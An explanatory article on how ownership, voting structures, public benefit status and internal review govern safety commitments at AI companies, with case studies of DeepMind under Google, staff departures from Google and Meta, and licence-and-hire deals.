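# Founder-led AI companies and the governance of safety commitments

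## Who controls a company, and what a safety commitment is

Founder-led AI companies are AI developers whose founders still run them or hold enough votes to decide who does. Several of the best known grew out of distrust of another company. OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity, partly as a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, then spent years trying to keep some control over safety. Most of these companies have publicly promised to test their systems for dangers, and some have promised to hold systems back. They have also needed enormous sums from investors who expect a return. When the promises conflict with investors' expectations, company law strongly affects the outcome because it determines who appoints the decision-makers and who can sue them.

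### Owning, voting and running

A share is part ownership of a company. It entitles the holder to part of the value the company produces and usually carries a vote, though a company can issue shares with many votes or with none. Shareholders mainly vote to elect the board of directors. They also vote on a few major decisions, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the founding document that sets out the company's purpose and the rights of each kind of share. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. Shareholders cannot simply give orders to the board or the chief executive, because the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, puts the management of every corporation under its board.

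A dispute at MPower Financing, a Delaware company that lends to international students, shows how little the majority of owners can do once a board has decided. *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (Cook, 2026) sets out the facts as the complaining shareholders alleged them, because a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's business court, works from the allegations at that early stage. MPower's loan terms required it to hold $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise the money elsewhere. Two funds that had lent to it and already owned about a quarter of its shares offered $20 million. In exchange, they wanted the right to turn nearly $109 million of old debt into shares at about a seventh of the 2021 price, which would lift their stake to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares objected in writing and asked for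 a vote, but three independent directors approved the deal without one being held. The contract also gave the funds the right to appoint seven directors and a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

A board is restrained by fiduciary duty, a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it must serve. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors must try to raise the company's value for shareholders over the long run, and may help workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end. When directors sell control of the company, courts have gone further and required them to get the best price reasonably available, a rule lawyers call Revlon after a 1986 case.

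On a strict reading, this means that a director who thinks an AI model is dangerous may delay it because a disaster would cost the shareholders money, but not simply because strangers would get hurt. In practice, directors have more freedom than this suggests. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a legitimate decision if they had no conflict of interest and informed themselves properly. A board that wants to be careful can nearly always find a long-run commercial reason for caution.

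### Votes without ownership

Founder control is the power of a company's founders to win shareholder votes or choose directors, whatever share of the company they own. The usual tool is dual-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others, so founders can sell stock and still keep control. Dual-class stock used to be unusual among technology companies. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found it in 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, compared with fewer than one in ten of those that have listed since 1980.

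Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each, and everyone else owns the other 90, with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, while owning 10% of the company. A founder who owns a fraction *f* of the company, with *k* votes per share when all other shares have one, has *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. Shareholders normally vote on each board seat separately, so whoever has a majority of the votes fills every seat.

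Now suppose the company raises money by selling new one-vote shares, and the founder buys none.

| Shares in existence | Founder's ownership | Founder's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% | 52.6% |
| 110 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 125 | 8.0% | 46.5% |
| 150 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 34.5% |

The founder loses the outright majority once the company has issued a tenth more stock. Practical control lasts longer, because many small shareholders never vote. At 125 shares the founder has 100 votes against 115, but still wins if the holders of 16 of the other shares don't vote. Founders lose control faster by selling their own stock, since charters commonly strip the extra votes from a share when it changes hands. If the founder in the first row sells a single share, the founder has 90 votes against 91.

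A founder who expects to raise a lot of money therefore needs stronger protection than ten votes a share. The company could sell new investors shares with no votes, which would keep the founder at 53% of the vote permanently. It could also fix the founders' portion of the vote directly, as in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where a single founders' share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

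Large investors dislike open-ended arrangements of this kind and ask for a sunset clause, a rule that ends special voting rights on a date or after a stated event. The event may be the founders' departure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that Anthropic's founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. The event may also be dilution of the founder's ownership below a set level. A clause with a threshold just over 5% would take effect in the last row of the table.

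Most founders with extra votes face no date by which they must give them up. *Dual Class* (Jenkins, 2025) cites a count by the research firm Minerva Analytics of 259 American companies with unequal votes. Almost four-fifths had some kind of sunset clause, and 120 had one triggered by dilution, but only 24 had a time limit. Six of those met the seven-year limit recommended by the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders.

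### Writing a mission into the company

Some AI companies have also tried to change what their directors must aim at by becoming public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

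Few people can enforce the duty to balance. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people whom the purpose is supposed to benefit, so a member of the public who fears an unsafe model cannot sue the directors for neglecting that purpose. Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a private company worth $100 billion, that is a $2 billion stake, which limits enforcement to the founders, the biggest investors and perhaps a large group of employees acting together. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is smaller, so many more shareholders can sue.

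The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Directors face little personal risk. If they have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a company shield its directors from damages, unless the charter says otherwise.

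Lawsuits are correspondingly rare. Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen listed or about to list. But no Delaware court had ruled on their directors' duties until 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco. That was the ruling about MPower, a public benefit corporation. The plaintiffs were investors who thought the directors should have looked harder for a better deal, and they were not suing to defend the company's mission.

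The shareholders lost, for reasons that matter to AI companies. Cook held that the duty to get the best price does not apply to directors who must by law weigh other interests. He left open whether a court should still look more closely than usual at a sale of control. The statute protects any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. In their complaint, the shareholders challenged only the directors' search for a higher price. They did not allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about the students or the company's purpose, so the protection applied. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, concluded that this protection works much like the ordinary business judgment rule, and advised boards to record in their minutes that they had considered each interest.

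The form therefore does more to permit caution than to require it. A board has little to fear from its shareholders if it holds back a profitable model, but it is nearly as well protected if it releases the model, so long as it can show that it considered the risks.

Changing who picks the directors is a stronger measure. A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit company, as OpenAI's foundation does by appointing every member of the company's board. A charity has no shareholders, and state attorneys general supervise it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar role, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company electing a majority of its board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a purpose trust. Such a trust has no beneficiaries who can sue a careless trustee,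 as an ordinary trust does, so its founding agreement has to name someone else to enforce it. Anthropic's agreement named the company and shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, which again left the public without standing. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

Such structures have almost no track record. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) found only one earlier case of self-appointed guardians of a mission who could override investors, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounted the case. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission.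 In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, which the directors had tried to prevent.

The ice cream dispute shows that a party with money and lawyers can sometimes get around a right that looks secure on paper, though one such case is weak evidence about AI. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a similar experience in 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributed his return to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce that the company could not replace.

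### Promises a company can rewrite alone

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to test, limit, delay or stop AI development or release under stated conditions. Many of these commitments concern frontier models, which are at or near the limit of current AI capability. For example, a company might promise to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold it back if so. A safety framework is the document in which a company publishes such promises, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

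A company that wrote its own safety framework can generally rewrite it. Managers draft a new version, and the board approves it if the company's rules require that. Promises made this way can still have some force, since employees may have joined because of them and a public retreat is embarrassing, but nobody outside the company can require it to keep the old version. A commitment is binding when the company needs someone else's consent to change it and someone can go to court or impose a penalty if the company ignores it. A contract, a charter or a law can make a commitment binding.

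Safety commitments differ in strength and in whom they restrain. A contract restrains the company only as long as the other party is willing to enforce it. A charter amendment normally needs a proposal from the board and a vote of the shareholders. This is a serious obstacle for a chief executive with few votes, but hardly any obstacle for a founder who has 53% of them and chose the board. A company can't change a law itself, though it can lobby for changes.

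OpenAI has made both kinds of change to its obligations. During its 2025 restructuring, it removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to get permission for the same restructuring. The one it regards as most important requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote the Ben & Jerry's paper with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that the missing word mattered little, because the attorneys general still require a focus on safety. He added that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement, should it get in the way of selling shares to the public. Binding commitments can also change, but the company has to ask for permission.

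### What pushes against a commitment

Founders' judgement is one source of pressure on safety commitments. A founder with a majority of the votes can keep or drop an expensive promise against the wishes of every other shareholder, and might drop it after sincerely deciding that the danger was smaller than it looked. Founders also leave or die, so Fried's advice to judge a structure over decades, with less congenial successors in mind, applies to them as much as to trustees.

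The need for capital weakens founders' control more slowly, until the money runs short. New shares dilute votes, as the table shows, and new investors may ask for vetoes or board seats. MPower gave up control because of a shortfall in the millions. Frontier AI costs far more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus (the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public), Mowshowitz (2026) put the money Anthropic had raised at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Some of the industry's money comes from strategic investors, which also sell to, buy from or compete with the company they fund, so a disagreement with one can threaten the supply of chips as well as cash. A company's mission can also make capital more expensive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested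 that some investors might value the stock at a discount because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

Competition is the hardest pressure to address through legal drafting, because a company's charter does not bind its rivals. A company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to a firm that did not, and its founders may then conclude that the delay made nobody safer. Mowshowitz saw this pressure in Anthropic's filing. In his reading, the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own initiative but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

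## DeepMind: trying to keep control of safety inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014. The founders wanted Google's money and computers, but also a say over what would happen to any AGI they built. They won some promises at the sale, then negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

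### The terms of the sale

Google bought DeepMind for $600 million, according to Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*. Hassabis could have refused to sell, because DeepMind still had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. He spent much of 2013 negotiating terms. In the year before the sale, the companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it, and prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Hassabis said after the sale that the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of the technology.

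Hodson's account of the contract comes from one anonymous person familiar with the deal, who thought it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the board members' names were still secret five years after the sale.

As described, the agreement was stronger than a safety framework, which a company can rewrite alone. Its weakness was that the two parties were DeepMind and Google, so after the sale DeepMind would have had to sue its parent company to enforce it. As sole shareholder, Google could replace the directors who would decide whether to sue. An outside charity with a veto, or founders who had signed in their own names, could have sued without Google's permission, but Hodson reported no such arrangement.

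The agreement also applied only to AGI, which has no accepted test. Whoever decides whether a system counts as AGI therefore decides whether the board has any power over it. Until a system was judged to be AGI, Google could direct DeepMind's work as any owner would.

DeepMind also depended on Google for money. It lost £282 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff alone. It billed other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet, £54 million that year, enough to cover about a sixth of its costs. Its research also needed vast amounts of computing power. If the founders had walked out, they would have had to leave the technology behind and find new sources of money and computing power.

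They did have some informal leverage. Many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather employ them at a distance than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's victories at the board game Go brought Google good publicity. Larry Page, one of Google's founders and then Alphabet's chief executive, was sympathetic. Hodson concluded that Google had not interfered much in its first five years of ownership, so this leverage had some effect. But it depended on particular people and on continued success.

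A dispute over medical data showed how quickly Google could act. In 2016 DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman, which built an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman promised that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services, and he appointed an independent panel to review the work. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and, five days later, announced that it would absorb DeepMind's, with three days' notice to the partner hospitals.

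DeepMind replied that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that running Streams as a Google service did not let Google use the patient data in other products. But the review panel had no power to stop the transfer. One member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. According to people familiar with the episode, Suleyman had scoffed at his request to give members the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended the panel, saying its members could speak openly, without a duty of confidentiality.

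### The talks that ended in 2021

Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* recounted a May 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had called off the talks on DeepMind's independence and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), DeepMind's managers had sought independence because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

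DeepMind had proposed several structures. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a legal form of the kind that nonprofit groups use. In a spin-out, Google would have given up some of its shares, and perhaps enough votes that it could no longer choose the whole board. Under a nonprofit form, Google would probably have had no shares to vote. Either change could have limited Google's power to choose the people who ran DeepMind, which the 2014 contract had left intact.

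Google had little reason to agree. It already owned everything the managers were asking it to share, and it had invested billions of dollars in AI, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, regarded as key to the company's future. Hassabis could have refused to sell DeepMind in 2013, but by 2021 the founders could only threaten to resign. Suleyman had already moved to a policy job at Google, and he later co-founded the AI company Inflection.

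Instead of independence, DeepMind got another ethics board, which Singh described as staffed mostly with Google executives. These executives worked for the company whose decisions they were reviewing, so the board was a weaker check than a panel that included the three founders. The talks also cast doubt on the 2014 agreement, since managers who believed they already held an enforceable right over AGI would have had less reason to spend years asking for a new structure.

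### From research lab to product division

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google treated it as an emergency. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Pichai said the aim was to move faster. A year later, in a note to staff titled *Building for our AI future*, he credited the merger with accelerating Gemini, the company's family of AI models, and described further changes meant to simplify decisions.

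The merger made any safety veto more damaging to Google. DeepMind had been a laboratory whose inventions Google might or might not use, and a right to block one of them would have deprived Google of a future opportunity. Gemini now runs in Google's search engine and in an app with more than 950 million monthly users, so an independent board with power over Gemini would have power over Google's main business.

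Google then moved control of Gemini away from Hassabis in stages. In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional role of Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up running DeepMind day to day. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, advising on models and research (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, but Google left the title of DeepMind chief executive vacant.

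There are two accounts of why Hassabis stepped back. In the first, he preferred science to management and had been handing over duties for a year. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Google and Hassabis himself. In the second, which Constantin called sharper, Hassabis had demanded and won more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator in 2024. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three engineers who said the change moved power to Google's headquarters in California and cost DeepMind some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

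Both accounts may be partly true, but the reporting line changed either way. The founder who negotiated the 2014 terms is now an adviser, and the person who runs the laboratory answers to Google's chief executive. DeepMind's recent output fits the engineers' description better than the spokesperson's. It released two Gemini 4 models within a few weeks that autumn, along with speech software, a generator of virtual worlds and tools for building AI agents, according to the Chinese news article *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* ("From research lab to AI product factory, DeepMind is changing Google"; 凤凰网科技, 2026).

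### The pledge against weapons

In 2018, after an intense backlash over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google published AI Principles that committed it not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google deleted those commitments in February 2025, which it could do without anyone else's consent. Hassabis and a Google colleague publicly defended the change, arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI.

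In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the limits on military use that Hassabis had described after the sale. Google could argue that the agreement doesn't break that promise, because the limits covered only what DeepMind had built before the merger, and Gemini came from the merged laboratory.

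Staff objected more strongly than the founders did. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June after months of arguing against the deal internally. These objections had not changed the contract by August, when Nolan described the dispute.

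London staff also began a campaign for a union in May, the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier AI company. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. A recognised union would give employees a standing right to negotiate that does not depend on Pichai's goodwill. The founders never obtained such a right. But unions mostly bargain over pay and conditions, so this one might have little say over who buys Gemini.

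Competition made the objectors' position harder. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI off classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military to stop using its products.

### Who can stop a Gemini release

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal Launch Review forum formally approves model releases, and other reviews cover the applications that Google builds on the models. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council can only make recommendations to the board and management, whereas the 2014 agreement gave a panel control over AGI.

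Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets the company's rules for dangerous models. It defines Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. One is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost. Others concern help with biological or cyber attacks. Staff test a new model against these levels before its first release. If it has reached one, they must add safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted that argument.

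The framework does not identify this function. Its governance section is a single paragraph, which states that Google has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating disagreements. A researcher at GovAI, a group that studies AI governance, objected in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the section does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outside experts take part only when Google wants them to. The researcher also noted that the new version refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind".

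The test itself leaves a lot of discretion to whoever decides. When Google judges whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what rival models can already do. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little danger. This is reasonable for any single decision, since an attacker could use the other model instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges part of the problem in the framework, noting that some precautions protect society only if the whole industry adopts them.

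The forum sits below an ordinary chain of command. Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory and reports to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes in Alphabet through shares with ten votes each, so they have the most say over who is on the board. Any of these people could probably hold Gemini back. As far as the published rules show, the safety staff's superiors could overrule a refusal. Hassabis could object, but nothing in the August memos gives him a vote.

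Google's system is not publicly known to have stopped a release on safety grounds. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates in 2026, but the DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the company's neglect of coding ability. The forum may well have forced changes to models in private, and Google gave outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, access to Gemini 3 before its release. In an August memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that they must work with "absolute intention and velocity".

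### What the founders gained by selling

The first argument for the sale is financial. DeepMind had raised about £2 million from its early backers, and by 2017 it was losing more than a hundred times that amount every year. Google covered the losses, so Hassabis never had to seek new investors or rush out a product to impress them. His researchers spent years on Go and on predicting the shapes of proteins, and the protein work won him and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel prize in 2024. Without Google, DeepMind would have had to pay for this research by selling games, which was risky because Hassabis had closed his previous games studio in 2005 after a run of disappointing releases. An independent DeepMind would probably have ended up asking a large technology company for computing power anyway, as OpenAI and Anthropic later did.

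Hassabis also makes a case for influence from inside. He told staff in August 2026 that AGI felt close and that giving up daily management would leave him free to "help influence what is to come". Someone Pichai listens to can affect decisions before outsiders hear about them. DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt a safety framework, and the GovAI researcher judged the latest version a real improvement, with earlier warning thresholds and tighter security against theft. Some of this may be due to Hassabis and his colleagues, though nobody can observe what Google would have done without them.

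Influence without a vote or a veto has to be won again whenever the company's priorities change. Hassabis had the most influence while Google needed his researchers and his reputation. By the time he stepped back, Gemini had fallen behind its rivals and several of the best-known researchers had left. He would have kept a vote or a veto despite these setbacks.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the day Hassabis stepped back. He and several colleagues were starting Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation for scientific research. He told the *New York Times* that they might make decisions that were not purely in the new company's financial interest. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing power.

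## Leaving Google and Meta: the complaints, and what became of the new companies

Before he left Google himself, Jeff Dean often spoke for the company when others left. In 2020, as its head of research, he defended its treatment of Timnit Gebru, who said that Google had fired her over a paper criticising large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots. People who left Google and Meta over the next five years gave very different reasons. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas quit in 2021 because Google wouldn't release the chatbot they had built. Geoffrey Hinton left in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and praised Google when he left. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 after falling out with its management over research. The founders of Character.AI and Inflection, two of the companies started by former Google staff, left for large technology firms in 2024 and did not take their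 companies' obligations with them.

### Who decides what researchers may publish

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI group. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper asked whether language models could become too big and, according to AI News (2021), whether they could increase prejudice and inequality. Search engines and digital assistants rely on such models, so the paper directly concerned Google's business. Fortune (2020) reported that Google asked Gebru to withdraw it.

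Gebru objected to the procedure as well as the decision. The criticism of her paper came through human resources in a confidential document, and Google would not tell her who had contributed to it. In an email quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, she told colleagues that writing more documents would achieve nothing because there was "zero accountability". She had also set conditions and told Google she would respond after her holiday. Google treated this as a resignation and accepted it, but Gebru said she had not resigned.

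Explaining Google's position, Dean told the staff that Gebru had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although internal review takes two weeks, and that it had gone forward without the reviewers' comments. He also thought it lacked references to recent research. VentureBeat doubted this objection because the draft mostly described problems that researchers already understood well. Information Age reported that a group of dissenting employees said Google's internal process had at first approved the paper. Both sides may be right about the approval, since Dean's complaint was that it came before the reviewers had replied. His objection about the references looks weaker, because an academic conference published the paper in 2021, though it may have been revised first.

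More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Mitchell also lost her job. In May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, but the larger group would still have reported to managers who could block its papers. DeepMind's outside health panel had no power to stop anything, but its members could criticise the company in public. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit where she could publish without a technology company's approval.

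Freedom to speak was also an issue in Hinton's departure from Google, but he had no quarrel with the company. His research on neural networks underlies most current AI, and he had worked part-time at Google for a decade. According to WHDH, he said he left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly". His case shows only that even a famous scientist on good terms with the company felt that working there limited what he could say, though many people drew broader conclusions from it.

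### The chatbot Google held back

De Freitas was an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns, when he began building a chatbot as a side project in about 2018. A 2020 Google research paper described the program, then called Meena, which had been trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. The team wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the company's AI Principles. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, gave that account in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

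Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The team added data and computing power and renamed the program LaMDA. The two men tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked the pair to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that November. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

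Google answered that a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day, and that it had to be more careful than a small startup. Microsoft's experience gave this some support. In 2016 it withdrew its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and in 2023 it limited its Bing chatbot after some unhinged replies. But people familiar with Google also said that executives feared damage to its reputation and to search advertising, which supplied most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. Safety and self-interest both favoured waiting, so we can't tell from the refusal how much Google would have given up for safety alone.

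In February 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. It also said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, which may be true. Still, Google had resisted its own engineers' requests for more than two years and began moving towards a release within months of ChatGPT's success.

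Mustafa Suleyman's reasons for leaving Google in 2022 are less clear. As a founder of DeepMind he had an obvious grievance, because Google had ended the laboratory's independence talks the year before, but he had already moved from DeepMind to Google itself. He next co-founded Inflection, which built a consumer chatbot called Pi. That suggests he wanted to release AI to the public quickly, as Shazeer and De Freitas did, though it doesn't rule out that he was concerned about who controlled the technology.

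### LeCun's quarrel with Meta

LeCun spent 12 years at Meta, first as founding director of its AI research laboratory and then as chief AI scientist. The company changed direction in 2025, after its language model Llama 4 fell short of expectations. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which labels data for training AI, and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Fortune, 2025). LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. Mark Zuckerberg, whose shares give him voting control of Meta, wanted to release language models and products faster.

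LeCun thought this was the wrong research. In a January 2026 newspaper interview, summarised by NYU's Courant Institute (2026), he warned that the industry's focus on language models was leading to a "dead end". He wanted systems that understand and reason about the physical world. Language models have continued to improve quickly since then, which counts against a strong version of his warning but doesn't settle whether they can become the systems he wants.

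He also objected to the management. He told the *Financial Times* that Wang learned fast but had "no experience with research", as quoted in Ngo (2026), *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*. LeCun was not a neutral witness, because Meta had placed Wang above him and he was about to start a company based on the opposite bet. Most seriously, he admitted that Meta had published misleading test results for Llama 4, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Those results concerned the model's performance, but outsiders also rely on a company's own tests when they judge whether its models are dangerous.

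LeCun confirmed his departure from Meta on 18 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Meta had declined to invest in his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, but planned to partner with it. In 2026 he was executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University, according to his biography in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

No single reform would have satisfied all these people. Gebru's paper dealt with the risks of programs like LaMDA, and she was fighting to publish it while Shazeer and De Freitas were trying to get LaMDA released. Google could not have moved toward either side's position without further upsetting the other. LeCun's main dispute with Meta was about which research would work. The departures are poor evidence that large technology firms are generally reckless or too cautious, but they do show that senior researchers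 had little power to change a decision except by leaving. Those who founded companies no longer answered to their old managers, but they needed money to train models.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Training a large language model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before it earns anything. A startup may also have to rent its computing power from Google, Microsoft or Amazon while competing with them. If the startup runs low on money, or its founders decide they can't keep up, a large firm may offer a licence-and-hire deal, in which it licenses the startup's technology and hires its founders without buying the company.

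Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024. It hired nearly all of Inflection's employees to start a new consumer AI division, which Suleyman led, and paid around $650 million to license Inflection's technology, according to OODA Loop (2024). Google's deal with Character.AI followed that August and was worth $2.7 billion. It had several parts:

- Google obtained a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language models as they then stood. Character.AI kept the models and could license them to others.
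- Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 researchers took jobs at Google DeepMind. Roughly 100 employees stayed where they were.
- Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.
- Employees received cash for the shares they had already earned, and would get more as the rest of their grants came due, as techyes reported.
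- Ownership of Character.AI passed to its remaining employees. Dominic Perella, the general counsel who became interim chief executive, called this "maybe unheard of in Silicon Valley", in a remark quoted by EM360Tech.

The buyer ends up with most of what it would want from an acquisition, but the legal position is quite different.

| | Ordinary acquisition | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|
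| The startup's shares | The buyer owns them | Other people own them |
| Founders and chosen researchers | Work for a company the buyer owns | Take new jobs with the buyer |
| Technology | The buyer controls it | The buyer may use it |
| Customers, debts and lawsuits | Come with the company | Stay with the startup |
| Charter and stated mission | Come with the company, though the new owner may change them | Stay with the startup |

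A deal of this kind can be quick because the buyer doesn't have to take over a whole company and its problems. It may also avoid the government review that a large merger usually faces, though regulators can still treat it as a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did so in 2024 with Microsoft's Inflection arrangement, then cleared it because it saw no serious threat to competition.

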